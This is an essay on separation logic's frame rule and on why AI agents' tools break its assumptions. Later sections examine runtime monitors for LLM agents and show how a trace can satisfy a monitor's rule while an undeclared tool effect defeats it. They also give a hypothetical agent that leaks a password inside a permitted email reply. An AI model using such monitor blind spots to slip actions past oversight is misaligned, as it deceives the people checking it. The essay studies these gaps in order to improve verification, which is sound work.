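The Hoare triple {P} C {Q} means that if the command C starts in a state where P is true, it does not fault, and if it finishes, Q is true at the end. For programs without pointers, if {P} C {Q} is valid and C doesn't assign to any variable in R, then {P ∧ R} C {Q ∧ R} is also valid, so the unrelated fact R still holds after the command. Reynolds calls this the rule of constancy and notes that it is vital for proofs of large programs, because an author can specify a command by the few variables it uses and add facts about other variables later.

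The rule breaks when two variables can point to the same cell, which programmers call aliasing. The triple {x ↪ −} `[x] := 4` {x ↪ 4} is valid, and the command assigns to no variable, since it changes the cell and not x. The rule of constancy would then allow a proof of:

{x ↪ − ∧ y ↪ 3} `[x] := 4` {x ↪ 4 ∧ y ↪ 3}

Suppose x and y both have the value 10 and address 10 contains 3, so the precondition is true. After the command, address 10 contains 4, so y ↪ 3 is false. Although y ↪ 3 doesn't mention x, it describes the cell that x points to. The same thing could happen in a file store where two names lead to one file.

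An author could repair the triple by adding x ≠ y to the precondition. She would then need a similar inequality for every other cell she wants to track.

### The frame rule

O'Hearn's solution was to use the separating conjunction in place of the ordinary one. The frame rule is:

From {P} C {Q}, infer {P * R} C {Q * R}, provided that C modifies no variable that occurs free in R.

A variable occurs free in R if the truth of R can depend on its value. A specification of C needs to describe only C's footprint, and the frame rule extends it to any larger heap. *Enabling Concise and Modular Specifications in Separation Logic* (Jensen, 2014) describes the problem with pointer programs as knowing what data they leave unmodified, and calls the frame rule separation logic's "one simple general answer".

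The condition on variables is necessary because the star splits the heap but not the store. The triple {x ↦ 7} `y := x` {x ↦ 7} is valid, since copying x into y doesn't touch the heap. Let R be y ↦ 3. Without the condition, the rule would give {x ↦ 7 * y ↦ 3} `y := x` {x ↦ 7 * y ↦ 3}. But after the command, y points to the same cell as x, so the postcondition is false. The cell that contained 3 hasn't changed, but y no longer points to it.

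The example for a full proof is the program `[x] := 2 ; [y] := 5`, starting with two separate cells that both contain 0. The goal is to prove that the cells end up containing 2 and 5. The lecture slides *Software Specification* use the program's first command to illustrate the frame rule.

1. The basic rule for writing to memory gives {x ↦ −} `[x] := 2` {x ↦ 2}. It mentions only the cell that the command touches.
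2. If x ↦ 0 is true then so is x ↦ −, so {x ↦ 0} `[x] := 2` {x ↦ 2}.
3. Apply the frame rule with y ↦ 0 as R. The command assigns to no variable, so the side condition is satisfied. This gives {x ↦ 0 * y ↦ 0} `[x] := 2` {x ↦ 2 * y ↦ 0}.
4. In the same way, {y ↦ 0} `[y] := 5` {y ↦ 5}. Apply the frame rule with x ↦ 2 as R to get {x ↦ 2 * y ↦ 0} `[y] := 5` {x ↦ 2 * y ↦ 5}. The order of the two sides of a star doesn't matter.
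5. The postcondition of step 3 is the precondition of step 4, so the commands can run one after the other: {x ↦ 0 * y ↦ 0} `[x] := 2 ; [y] := 5` {x ↦ 2 * y ↦ 5}.

No step contains the formula x ≠ y, because the star in the precondition already implies it. If x and y are the same address, the precondition is false, and the triple holds whatever the program does.

Suppose the heap has 10,000 other cells, and let R describe all of them. One more use of the frame rule proves that the program leaves them unchanged. The author doesn't need to write a separate formula for each cell, or even know what the cells are when specifying the program.

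### Why the rule is sound

We can infer what a program leaves alone from a triple, even though the triple doesn't mention it, because a valid triple requires that the program not fault. The program must run without a memory error on every heap that satisfies the precondition, including the smallest. The precondition therefore has to cover every existing cell that the program uses, since the program would otherwise fault on a heap without that cell.

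The frame rule would be unsound if a triple {P} C {Q} counted as valid whenever Q is true at the end of every run that finishes, even if other runs fault. Then {emp} `[x] := 4` {emp} would be valid, because the command always faults on an empty heap, so no run finishes. The frame rule with x ↦ 3 as R would give {x ↦ 3} `[x] := 4` {x ↦ 3}, which is false because the cell ends up containing 4.

The proof of soundness also needs two facts about how commands behave on heaps of different sizes. Yang and O'Hearn (2002), in *A Semantic Basis for Local Reasoning*, proved the rule sound on the basis of such facts, which usually go by these names:

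- **Safety monotonicity:** if a command doesn't fault on a heap, it doesn't fault on that heap with more cells added.
- **The frame property:** if a command doesn't fault on a small heap, then any result it can reach on a larger heap consists of a result it can reach on the small heap, together with the extra cells, unchanged.

Together they make precise the idea of locality, that what a program does depends on its footprint and changes nothing outside it. The argument for the frame rule starts by supposing that {P} C {Q} is valid and that the heap h satisfies P * R, so h splits into a part h₀ that satisfies P and a part h₁ that satisfies R.

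1. By the triple, C doesn't fault on h₀. By safety monotonicity, it doesn't fault on h.
2. Suppose C finishes on h with the final heap h′. By the frame property, C can also finish on h₀ with some heap h₀′ and the same final variables, and h′ is h₀′ together with h₁.
3. By the triple, Q is true of h₀′.
4. R was true of h₁ at the start. The cells in h₁ are the same at the end, and by the side condition so are the variables in R, so R is still true of h₁. Hence Q * R is true of h′.

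The frame property can fail for a command that leaves the heap unchanged if its result depends on the whole heap. Suppose `n := count()` sets n to the number of cells in the heap. On an empty heap it sets n to 0, so {emp} `n := count()` {n = 0 ∧ emp} would be valid. The frame rule would then let us add y ↦ 3 to the precondition and postcondition and conclude that n is 0. But the heap now has one cell, so the command sets n to 1. Reynolds's language has no such command, but the tools that agents call might.

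Memory allocation can also break the frame rule. Suppose the allocator always used the lowest free address, and the lowest address was 1. On an empty heap, the command `x := cons(7)`, which allocates a cell containing 7, would always use address 1, so the triple {emp} `x := cons(7)` {1 ↦ 7} would be valid. With 1 ↦ 3 as R, the frame rule would then give the postcondition 1 ↦ 7 * 1 ↦ 3, which no heap satisfies. In Reynolds's language the allocator may pick any free address, so an author can't prove the first triple and the problem doesn't arise. Real allocators are often predictable, but the rule still works for programs that run on them as long as the proofs don't rely on which address the allocator picks.

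The rule is also complete in a limited sense. According to Reynolds, Yang showed that if we know only one valid triple for a command, the frame rule and three standard rules are enough to derive every other triple that follows from it. Someone writing a triple therefore doesn't need to add a list of frame axioms.

Testing a triple doesn't necessarily establish as much as proving it. Suresh, Korczynski and Vanegue (2026), in *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis*, used language models to write contracts, some of them in separation logic, for functions in two large C++ libraries. They compiled each contract into runtime checks and tried many generated inputs. With the best model, the contracts passed every check for about 86% of 651 functions in one library and 78% of 508 in the other. For x ↦ n, the check is that the cell at x contains n, and for a star it is that the two sides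 use disjoint sets of addresses. A function that also wrote to a third cell could pass both checks, because the function runs on the full heap, where that cell exists and the write doesn't fault. Applying the frame rule safely to these contracts therefore requires a further check on what else each function touches.

### Deriving frame conditions from a triple

The frame rule can save programmers from writing frame conditions about individual addresses. *Uniqueness is Separation* (O'Connor, Linares Arévalo and Rizkallah, 2023) works through an example from Cogent, a language whose type system allows only one live reference to any piece of mutable data. Cogent programs can call C functions, and C has no such restriction, so someone has to prove that each C function respects it.

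Let p be the set of pointers that a C function can reach from its input, and p′ the set that it can reach from its output. There are three conditions to prove for every pointer:

- If it is in p but not in p′, the function has freed it. (Leak freedom)
- If it is in p′ but not in p, it was free space before the call. (Fresh allocation)
- If it is in neither set, the memory at that address is the same before and after. (Inertia)

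Inertia is a frame condition that covers all memory outside p and p′. O'Connor and colleagues show that all three follow from a single triple. Its precondition is that the heap consists of one cell for each pointer in p, with any contents, and its postcondition is the same for p′. To prove inertia, we split the starting heap into the cells in p and the rest. By the frame rule, the final heap consists of the cells in p′ and the same rest. A pointer in neither set is therefore either in the rest, where nothing changed, or outside the heap both before and after.

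This triple doesn't specify what the function computes or refer to any address outside p and p′. The paper is a position paper with a proof sketch and doesn't report how much effort the method saves on real C code.

### Shared data that a program only reads

The frame rule is less helpful when a program shares data with the part of the heap that the author wants to keep. Reynolds's example is the procedure `copytree(i; j)`, which copies the tree at i and sets j to the address of the copy. Under its specification, a heap that starts as a tree at i ends as that tree and a separate copy at j, both representing the same expression. The procedure calls itself to copy the left branch, then the right. While it copies the left branch, the right branch is part of R, so the frame rule guarantees that the right branch stays unchanged.

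If the two branches may share cells, an author can't put a star between them, so the frame rule doesn't apply. In an example from Reynolds, the left branch represents ((3·4)·(5·6)), and the right branch is the pair (5·6), stored in the same cells that the left branch uses. The specification requires only that the left branch still represent the same expression after the call. A procedure could satisfy it by swapping the contents of the two pairs and also swapping the pointers to them, but the right branch would then be (3·4).

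The code of `copytree` never writes to an existing cell, but its specification is too weak to show this. Reynolds strengthens the specification by adding a variable p, which stands for any assertion, and requiring that if p is true of the heap before the call, it is still true of the original part of the heap afterwards. This is a frame condition, and the specification's author has to write and prove it herself.

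### Random programs

When a program makes random choices, the frame rule requires more than leaving R's part of the state unchanged. In probabilistic separation logic, which Gilles Barthe, Justin Hsu and Kevin Liao introduced in 2019, P * R means that P and R hold for statistically independent parts of the state, so learning the values in one part gives no information about the other. This is useful in cryptography, where a proof may need to show that a message an attacker sees is independent of a secret. The frame rule therefore also requires Q's part of the state to end up independent of R's part.

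The original probabilistic frame rule had two more side conditions besides the usual one on modified variables. One restricted which variables the postcondition could mention, based on the order in which the program reads and writes them. The other required the precondition to guarantee that certain variables, including any that the program reads before writing, have values. *Safety, Relative Tightness and the Probabilistic Frame Rule* (Jereb and Simpson, 2025) shows that both become unnecessary if a triple guarantees that the program doesn't fault. The paper's language has no heap cells, and a program faults if it reads a variable that has no value.

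They use the one-line program `X := X mod 2`, which replaces X by its remainder after division by 2, to show what goes wrong without the guarantee. Take the precondition "true" and the postcondition that X is 0 or 1. This triple is valid if faults don't count against it. Now suppose that a fair coin has set X and another variable Y either both to 0 or both to 1. The frame rule with "Y is 0 or 1" as R would give the postcondition that X is 0 or 1, Y is 0 or 1, and the two are independent. The program changes neither variable here, so both are 0 with probability 1/2. If they were independent, that probability would be 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the postcondition is false.

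With the guarantee, the triple is invalid from the start. Its precondition doesn't mention X, so it also holds in states where X has no value, and the program faults in those states. A valid triple needs a precondition that mentions X, such as "X = X", which is true whenever X has a value. The frame rule then adds R to this precondition with a star, which requires X and Y to be independent before the program runs. The coin example doesn't meet that requirement, so the rule no longer leads to a false conclusion.

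Jereb and Simpson's central theorem, relative tightness, plays the role of the frame property. Given the starting values of the precondition's variables, the starting values of all other variables give no further information about the final values of the postcondition's variables. The proof compares running the program on the full state with running it on the precondition's variables alone. The guarantee ensures that the smaller run can't fault. Every possible run on the smaller state has a matching run on the full state with the same probability. Since the probabilities of the runs on the smaller state add up to 1, the full state has no other runs that finish. The variables in R were independent of the precondition's variables at the start, and the program didn't modify them, so they are also independent of the postcondition's variables at the end.

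The theorem applies to programs with unrestricted loops, which the original logic did not allow, as long as they finish with probability 1. But it is about which triples are true and doesn't yet provide a practical way to prove them. Jereb has checked that the cryptographic examples from the original paper carry over, though only under that paper's restrictions on programs. He and Simpson have only a provisional rule for general loops and are still working on a full proof system.

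## Where agent tools break the conditions of the frame rule

A frame rule for tool calls would save a lot of work. Someone could prove a specification of `backup(f)` that mentions only f and its archive copy, and then infer that a backup leaves the other 10,000 files alone. The rule can also apply to states other than computer memory. *Local Action and Abstract Separation Logic* (Calcagno, O'Hearn and Yang, 2007) replaces the heap with any separation algebra, which is a set of states with a suitable operation for combining two compatible states into one. The states could be mailboxes or customer databases. Roughly, a command on these states is a local action if it satisfies safety monotonicity and the frame property.

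The hard part is finding tools that behave this way. The frame rule relies on facts that are true of Reynolds's small language and often false of the programs that agents call:

| What the reasoning relies on | A program on a heap | An agent's tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different names mean different locations | Each cell has one address | One file or record may have several names |
| Straying outside the footprint causes a fault | Access to a missing cell aborts the program | A broad credential lets the access succeed |
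| Behaviour is local | Each command names the cells it uses | Queries search whole tables, and paths cross directories |
| The proof covers all the code that runs | The prover has the program's text | Triggers and control loops run elsewhere |
| Reading changes nothing | `v := [x]` leaves the heap as it was | Opening a message may mark it as read |

### Two names for one thing

The separating conjunction rules out aliasing on a heap only because each cell has a single address.

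Suppose a developer treats the paths in the file store as addresses, and someone has made `latest.txt` a symbolic link to `report.txt`, so that any program that opens the first gets the second. The two paths differ, so this assertion looks true:

`report.txt` ↦ "draft" * `latest.txt` ↦ "draft"

Suppose the store has a tool `write(f, text)` with precondition f ↦ − and postcondition f ↦ text. By the frame rule, `latest.txt` still contains "draft" after the agent calls `write(report.txt, "final")`. But anyone who opens `latest.txt` reads "final".

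The remedy is to find a unique identifier. Unix-like systems give each file's contents a number, the inode, and two file names can point to the same inode. *Local Reasoning about POSIX File Systems*, by Gardner, Ntzik and Wright, separates the directory tree, which links names to inodes, from a heap that maps inodes to bytes. Two names for one file then lead to one cell. The user of a business tool often has no such identifier. A customer database might accept a customer number or an email address, and after a colleague merges two accounts, both old numbers might lead to the same record.

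Locations can also interfere without sharing a name. Suppose the file store has 4 GB left under its size limit, and the agent tries to upload two 3 GB files to different folders. Either upload would work alone, but the second fails. A rule that every user have a different email address has a similar effect. The call `set_email(2, "ana@example.org")` works in a table that contains only user 2, but fails if user 1 already has that address. Both cases violate safety monotonicity, since a call that works in a small state fails in a larger one.

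An author can repair both specifications by turning the hidden dependency into a location. She can treat free space as a quantity that the star divides, so that 4 GB splits into 3 GB and 1 GB but not into two shares of 3 GB. For the email rule, she can give every possible address a slot that is either free or taken, and put the new address's slot in the precondition. Ntzik and Gardner's *Reasoning about the POSIX File System* does this for directories. Its precondition for creating a directory called `tex` includes the fact that no entry has that name yet and the exclusive right to create one. The author can make these repairs only if she knows that the limit or the rule exists.

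### Access that ought to fail

The frame rule's soundness proof requires a program to fault when it accesses state its precondition doesn't cover. Suppose a tool `set_phone(customer, number)` has a precondition and postcondition that mention only one row of the `customers` table, but its code also overwrites the number in a second table, `marketing_contacts`. On a heap, testing the tool in the smallest state that satisfies the precondition would expose the second write, because it would hit a missing cell and abort.

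With a real database, neither the usual test nor the smallest state exposes it. The tool's server logs in with a credential, such as a password or token, that usually grants far more access than one call needs, so a tester who runs the tool on the full database sees a successful call. If she deletes the contact's row from `marketing_contacts` and tries again, the call probably still succeeds, because an SQL update that matches no rows is not an error.

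A narrower credential restores the fault. If the server's account can use only the `customers` table, the database rejects the second write with a permission error. The credential then acts as a precondition, limiting the call to the locations its specification mentions. The limit is usually coarser, since an account restricted to the `customers` table can often still change every customer in it. The tool's code may also catch the error and report success, so the error has to reach whoever checks the specification. The restriction must cover reads as well as writes, because a result that depends on data outside the footprint breaks the frame property, as `count()` did.

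### Calls that search the whole state

Suppose a support system has a tool `delete_closed()`, which deletes every closed ticket. On an empty table the call does nothing and returns no error, so {emp} `delete_closed()` {emp} is a valid triple. Let R be the assertion that ticket 7 exists and is closed. The frame rule then lets us prove that ticket 7 survives the call, and the same reasoning proves that `delete_closed()` never deletes anything.

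Restricting the credential doesn't help, because the tool is allowed to delete tickets. The author has to make the whole table the footprint, including the fact that it has no other rows. The frame rule then covers other tables, but she has to write a postcondition for the open tickets by hand. `clean_archive()` needs the same treatment, since its footprint depends on which copies are old.

Counters are a milder case. A tool that numbers new invoices in sequence behaves like the memory allocator that always picks the lowest free address. The tool's author can avoid a false proof by specifying only that the new number was unused.

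### What separation logics for file systems had to add

POSIX is the standard for the programming interface of Unix-like operating systems. Its file operations are a good test of local reasoning because a call can make one small change but read much of the directory tree. For example, `rmdir` removes a single empty directory but may look through much of the tree to find it.

Gardner and colleagues rejected two simple approaches. The first treats every path as a heap address. The heap then needs a constraint that the paths of all files and directories fit together, and renaming a directory changes the address of everything below it. The second uses a formula that describes the entire tree. Moving a directory into one of its own subdirectories is an error, so the specification of `rename` needs a check that the destination isn't inside the source. Two renames in a row need three such checks,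 and the number of checks grows faster than the length of the program.

Gardner and colleagues' logic lets a prover cut a subtree out of the directory tree and put it in a separate heap cell, leaving a marker in its place. The cell carries a path promise, for example that the subtree is at the end of `/opt`. Apart from the program's variables, the triple for `rmdir` mentions only the cell with the empty directory and its promise. A frame rule still works, but the promise limits R to directory trees that agree with it. They used this logic to verify a software installer, proving that it either installs the program or leaves the file system unchanged.

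The method covered only paths that run straight down the tree. Real paths may contain `..`, which means the parent directory, or pass through symbolic links. Gardner and colleagues expected to handle these by adding obligations, which would require a program to preserve certain paths. Ntzik and Gardner found that this doesn't work because the update itself can break a path, so "the local update has a global effect". For example, `/usr/lib/tex/../latex` leads into `tex`, back out, and then into `latex`. If a program removes `tex`, this path stops working even though `latex` is untouched.

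Their new logic attaches a number between 0 and 1 to each directory entry in an assertion. The number 1 is the exclusive right to change the entry. A fraction is a right to read it while others do too. The number 0, which they call a shadow permission, means that the entry exists before the update but may not exist afterwards. A path that passes through the very directory a program is about to remove gets a shadow permission for it. The logic has a different frame rule, with a new connective in the postcondition, written here as ⊛:

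From {P} C {Q}, infer {P * R} C {Q ⊛ R}.

The ⊛ means that R may be out of date. On a heap, R survives a call as it is, but here the prover has to use a set of axioms to make R consistent with Q before reasoning about the next command. Suppose R describes the directory `/usr/local` by the path `/usr/lib/tex/../../local`, and the program removes `tex`. The directory itself hasn't changed, but the prover has to shorten its path to `/usr/lib/../local`. If the program's next command uses the old path, she can't prove that command's precondition.

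Ntzik and Gardner applied the logic to `rm -r`, the standard command for removing a directory and everything in it. The version in busybox, a collection of small Unix utilities, calls itself on each entry in a directory, then removes the directory. If `/tmp/a` contains the directories `b` and `e`, a user might refer to it as `/tmp/a/b/..`. When the program removes `b` first, the path `/tmp/a/b/../e` stops working, so `e` is not removed. Ntzik and Gardner found this fault while attempting the proof, and found similar ones in the GNU Coreutils and FreeBSD versions. The fix is to convert the path to a direct one before starting. An agent can fail in the same way if it keeps a path or record number from an earlier call and one of its own calls makes it invalid.

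All of this concerns one program running alone. In *A Concurrent Specification of POSIX File Systems*, Ntzik, da Rocha Pinto and colleagues point out that a single file operation typically consists of several indivisible reads followed by an indivisible update. Another program can therefore move a directory while the operation is still looking up a path.

### Changes made by code outside the tool

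A proof about a tool's code covers only that code, but other programs may react to what the tool does. A cascading delete is a database rule that removes rows that refer to a deleted row. A trigger is code that the database runs when rows change. A webhook is a message that one service sends another when an event occurs. A reconcile loop is a program that repeatedly compares a system's actual state with the requested state and acts to make them match.

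| Mechanism | Where its rule is | When the change happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cascading delete | The database's schema | During the call |
| Trigger | Code stored in the database | Usually during the call |
| Webhook | The sender's settings and the receiver's code | Usually after the call, often in another organisation's system |
| Reconcile loop | A controller that runs continuously | After the call, and again whenever the state drifts |

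Kubernetes is a system that runs software across many machines. An operator or agent uses the command `kubectl apply` to submit a file that describes, for example, a service with three running copies. The command returns when the cluster has accepted the description, and controllers then start or stop copies until the cluster matches it, a process called a reconcile loop. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running several agents on shared state, and gives this command as an example of a call that can affect more than its arguments name. The paper concludes that the system can't derive a footprint from the call itself, so whoever registers a tool has to declare its footprint.

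That moves the problem to the person who writes the declaration. With cascades and triggers, she could in principle read the schema and treat the tool's code and the triggers as one program, and a triple may well be valid for that program. But an administrator can later change the program without touching the tool, as with the comments table that gave `delete(f)` a new effect. With a webhook, the receiver may be a firm whose code she will never see.

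Delay also makes "after the call" ambiguous. A tester who compares the cluster before `kubectl apply` and immediately after it may find that only the description has changed, because the controllers haven't acted yet. A postcondition may also be true when the call returns and false a minute later, for example if an agent sets a service to two copies and an autoscaler then adjusts the number according to load.

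### Reads that change something

The frame rule allows a read operation to change state, as long as its footprint includes every location it writes. A tool that fetches an email and marks it as read therefore needs the read flag in its footprint, but people assume that a tool called `get_message` writes nothing. If an agent opens 40 unread messages to find one invoice, a user who relies on the flag to see what she still has to answer may overlook the other 39.

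It matters more that reading has no side effects when several proofs share data. Fractional permissions let the two sides of a separating conjunction describe the same entry, as long as both only read it. If reading changes the entry, the sharing is unsound. Under a rate limit, calls to otherwise read-only tools change shared state. If a service accepts 100 requests an hour, one agent's searches can use up the allowance that another agent needs for a backup, even if the two agents share no files.

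Agents also read a great deal. Lyu and colleagues observe that they search entire repositories and list whole namespaces, the named divisions of a cluster. Even if a broad search changes nothing, it has a large footprint and so leaves little for R to describe.

### The choice of vocabulary

An author could in principle repair each of these failures by adding the missing item, such as an inode, an email slot or a read flag, to the footprint. On a heap, she knows when the footprint is complete because the model describes state only in terms of variables, addresses and their contents. The frame rule doesn't cover running time or power use, and programmers rarely expect it to.

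People who use an agent's tools have no such agreement. Suppose a tool exports a list of customers to a shared folder. A database administrator compares the tables and finds nothing changed. A privacy officer finds that personal data is now in a second place, and an accountant finds a charge for the transfer. Each is right about the properties they check, but someone else could always check different ones.

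They can't settle this by agreeing to include everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the presumption that most things stay the same is justified only for the right choice of objects and predicates. Fodor's fridgeons show why. A short formula can describe what switching off a fridge does to them, so the difficulty isn't one of notation. The encyclopedia compares this with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Goodman defined "grue" so that it applies to green things before some future date and to blue things after it. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, so the evidence favours "all emeralds are green" only for someone who already prefers the word "green". Likewise, a thousand test runs of a tool in which "nothing else changed" are evidence only about the properties the testers recorded.

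Researchers who check agents' traces also have to choose a vocabulary. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026), an essay that sets out a programming-languages agenda for reliable agents, proposes treating a run as a log of events. The designer of the checking system chooses which kinds of event to log. In one example, the log records only the reading and sending of emails, and the rule is that the agent may reply to a message unless it came from a no-reply address. An agent that reads a message, leaks a password and then sends a permitted reply satisfies the rule.

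Even with a fixed vocabulary of events, whether a run obeys a rule can depend on when the log records them. In another of their examples, the events are acquiring and releasing a resource, and a resource may not be acquired twice without a release in between. An agent acquires one and hands it to a sub-agent. The run obeys the rule if the log records the parent's release before the sub-agent starts, but breaks it if the log records the release after the sub-agent finishes.

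A defender of frame conditions can accept all of this and still argue that a frame over a well-chosen vocabulary is worth having. A user benefits from learning that a call changed no other customer's record, no backup and no access right, even if she doesn't learn whether it changed any timestamps. The work on file systems supports this argument. Ntzik and Gardner's model contains directories, file names, inodes and bytes but no dates, owners or access rights, yet it was good enough to find faults in three widely used programs.

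I think the reply is right under three conditions. First, the people who would bear the damage must be able to name what they want to protect before the call. Second, one party, such as the owner of a database, must control that part of the state and be able to read all of it. Third, nothing else must write there in the meantime, unless the owner can tell those changes from the call's. A company that runs an agent on its own copy of a database can meet all three.

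The reply is much weaker for disclosure. Leaking a password may leave every location in the company's systems unchanged and change only what someone outside knows. Barke and Murali suggest a default-restrictive model, in which the agent may take only actions that the specification explicitly allows. If it allows only reading and answering emails, the system can flag the leak as out of scope. This removes the need to list every bad action, but the system still has to observe the leak. A system that checks all network traffic can block a separate web request containing the password, but the list of allowed actions doesn't help if the agent puts the password in the text of a permitted email reply.

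### Resource logics in the 2026 agenda

Barke and Murali give 21 example specifications for agents, each with a logic that could express it. They use separation logic once, to require that sub-agents working in disjoint scopes share no resources. They describe this example as somewhere between a natural extension of current work and their own speculation. For tool calls, they suggest preconditions and postconditions in first-order logic, which they say are typical of existing work. None of the 21 specifies that a call leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

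Sub-agents are a sensible place to start because the program that launches them can arrange both the disjointness and the faults that the frame rule needs. For example, it can give each sub-agent a separate folder and a credential for only that folder. The user of somebody else's tool can't do this.

The division has to cover reading as well as writing. Lyu and colleagues ran two agents on a live Kubernetes cluster after a faulty update had left three services on a bad software image. One agent had to find and repair the affected services, and the other had to create a small test copy of one of them with the same image. The first agent listed the services before the test copy existed. The second read the bad image 4.5 seconds into the run and created the copy at 6.1 seconds, and the first made its repair at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but the test copy still had the bad image,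 which couldn't have happened if either agent had finished before the other began.

The two agents never wrote to the same object, so a rule against overlapping writes would have allowed the run. Separation logic would have forbidden it, because one agent read an image that the other was changing. This stricter rule also forbids harmless overlaps. Lyu and colleagues consider most conflicts between one agent's writes and another's broad reads harmless, such as when one agent adds a line to a log file that the other merely scanned.

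## How an omitted effect passes a check on the trace

A company that can't prove anything about its tools' footprints can still check its agent's calls with a monitor, a program that reads each tool call before the tool runs and blocks any call that would break a rule. For the file store, a sensible rule is that an agent may delete a file only after backing it up. This rule concerns the order of calls, so a monitor can check it from the trace alone.

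### A rule that the trace satisfies

Linear temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Its formulas are true or false at each position in a sequence of events. The rule for the file store needs two of the operators:

- G φ ("globally") is true at a position if φ is true there and at every later position.
- O φ ("once") is true at a position if φ is true there or at some earlier position.

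Let backup(f) mean that the current event is a call to back up f, and delete(f) that it is a call to delete f. The rule is then:

G(delete(f) → O backup(f))

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can use a formula of this form to make an agent check the distance of a trip before booking it. In the paper's semantics, each event becomes the set of the rule's propositions that are true of it. If none are true of an event, it stays in the sequence as an empty set. `clean_archive()` becomes an empty set because the rule doesn't mention it.

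Here is the rule for `report.txt` at each step, next to the real contents of the store:

| Call | O backup | delete → O backup | Live file | Archive copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `backup(report.txt)`, 2 March | true | true | present | present |
| `clean_archive()`, 5 May | true | true | present | absent |
| `delete(report.txt)`, 5 May | true | true | absent | absent |

The implication is true at all three positions, so the trace satisfies the rule, and no copy of the report remains.

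The formula is true of the call history, because the agent did back up the report before deleting it. But the rule's author presumably wanted a copy to exist at the time of the deletion, and she checked for an earlier backup call instead. That check is enough only if nothing removes the copy between the two calls.

The operator O hides this condition. A monitor can compute it one event at a time:

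O backup(f) now ↔ this event is backup(f) ∨ O backup(f) at the previous event

Apart from the notation, this is the successor state axiom for InArchive that an author would write from the tool descriptions alone. The completeness assumption is therefore part of the operator, and an author can rely on it without writing it down. However many times the agent calls `clean_archive()`, the verdict stays the same, because each call adds only an empty set.

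An omitted effect can also cause a false alarm. Suppose `write(f, text)` also archives a copy of the new text, but its description omits this. The agent calls `write(report.txt, "final")` and then `delete(report.txt)`. The trace contains no backup call, so O backup is false when the agent tries to delete the file, and the monitor blocks a deletion that would have been safe.

When a rule requires a backup, a false alarm does less harm than a missed violation, because the agent gets an error message and can satisfy the rule with one redundant backup. But which kind of omission leads to which error depends on the rule. Suppose an agent may publish a folder only if it contains no personal data. The monitor misses a violation if a tool copies a customer list into the folder without declaring it, and raises a false alarm if a tool removes such a list without declaring it.

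### Formulas over recorded calls and results

MENTOR translates a written manual, such as a company's travel rules, into temporal formulas and constraints on arguments. It then blocks calls that violate them and suggests compliant ones. The formulas can use the results of earlier calls. In the paper's running example, once a distance check returns less than 500 km, the agent may not book a flight on that route for the rest of the run. The lasting ban is harmless here because the distance between two cities doesn't change.

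Relying on the recorded history is riskier for another rule from the same example, which allows business class only if the user has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. The monitor takes both facts from the record, which still shows a full economy cabin if another passenger cancels after the agent's search. An author can write the rule to use the latest search, but this helps only if the agent searches again.

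Completed duties persist too. MENTOR prevents an agent from finishing while a required booking is missing, and a confirmed booking fulfils the duty. If a tool for changing the return flight also cancels the outbound one without reporting it, the duty stays fulfilled in the monitor, and the agent may finish without an outbound flight.

Anand and colleagues designed MENTOR to handle uncertainty about what tools will return. They model a run as a game in which the agent chooses a call and the environment determines its outcome, and the monitor blocks calls that would make a violation unavoidable. The environment's moves include only outcomes that appear in the record, so the model leaves out any change that the tool results don't show.

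The paper doesn't claim to prove that the formulas capture everything in a manual. Its main measure is the probability that an agent passes a task in all five of its runs. With the monitor, this probability rose from 62% to 77% for GPT-5.4 mini on one set of workplace tasks. This is good evidence that the monitor helps agents follow procedures. It would show that the procedures had their intended effect only if the tools' results were accurate and each fact the formulas carry forward stayed true until a recorded event updated it.

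Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present a similar monitor called ContrAgent. They express "a refund only after a policy check" in a form that gives the following rule for the file store, where U means "until":

(¬delete(f) U backup(f)) ∨ G ¬delete(f)

The rule is satisfied if the agent backs up f before deleting it, or never deletes f. After each event, ContrAgent simplifies the formula to what the rest of the run must still satisfy. After `backup(report.txt)`, the formula for that file simplifies to "true", so no later call can violate the rule for `report.txt`.

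A ContrAgent contract consists of an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. An author could therefore state the frame condition explicitly, for example by assuming that every listing of the archive after the backup includes the report. If the agent listed the archive after the clean-up, the monitor would detect that the assumption had failed and wouldn't count this as a violation by the agent. In the trace above, the agent never lists the archive, so nothing in the record contradicts the assumption.

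Xiao and colleagues prove that checking a run live and replaying its complete trace afterwards give the same verdict if violations of the rule always show up at some definite point in the run and the assumption is true of the trace. The backup rule meets these conditions if its assumption is simply "true". An administrator who replays the trace to find out what happened to the report will therefore find again that the agent followed the rule.

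Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on customer-service procedures in seven domains, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. With the monitor, the share of forbidden tasks that the agent correctly left undone rose from 32% to 98%, while the share of permitted tasks it completed fell from 91% to 90%. They also replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe traces from the same benchmark, and the contracts caught 75.1% of them. Giving the monitor perfect information about whether the main action had succeeded raised this only to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining misses to violations that their contracts don't cover, which more accurate readings of the trace would not fix.

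Some rules can't be checked from a trace. For τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, the contracts include the 37 policy rules that a program can decide from tool names, arguments and call order, and leave out rules that need facts from the database. But comparing database states can't simply replace checking the trace, because it misses some violations that the trace reveals. In 97–99% of the runs that Claude 3.7 passed according to the final database, it sent the user a message and called a tool in the same turn, which the policies forbid.

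### A trusted state that changes only by declared updates

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes the monitor's representation of the world explicit as a symbolic state, a table of named values that the program treats as trusted. Each tool has a precondition on this table and a postcondition on the table and the tool's result. The program runs a tool only if the precondition is true. If the result satisfies the postcondition, a function written for that tool computes the new table from the old one and the result. Otherwise the table stays as it was.

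The persistence assumption can be derived as follows. Let S(k) be the value in the table for the name k, and w(k) the real value. Suppose the two agree for every k before a call, and write S′ and w′ for the values afterwards. For the table to remain correct, S′(k) = w′(k) must hold for every k. If the update function doesn't change the value for k, then S′(k) = S(k) = w(k), so the requirement becomes w′(k) = w(k). That is a frame condition for this tool and this value, and the table needs one for each tool and each value that the tool's update function doesn't change.

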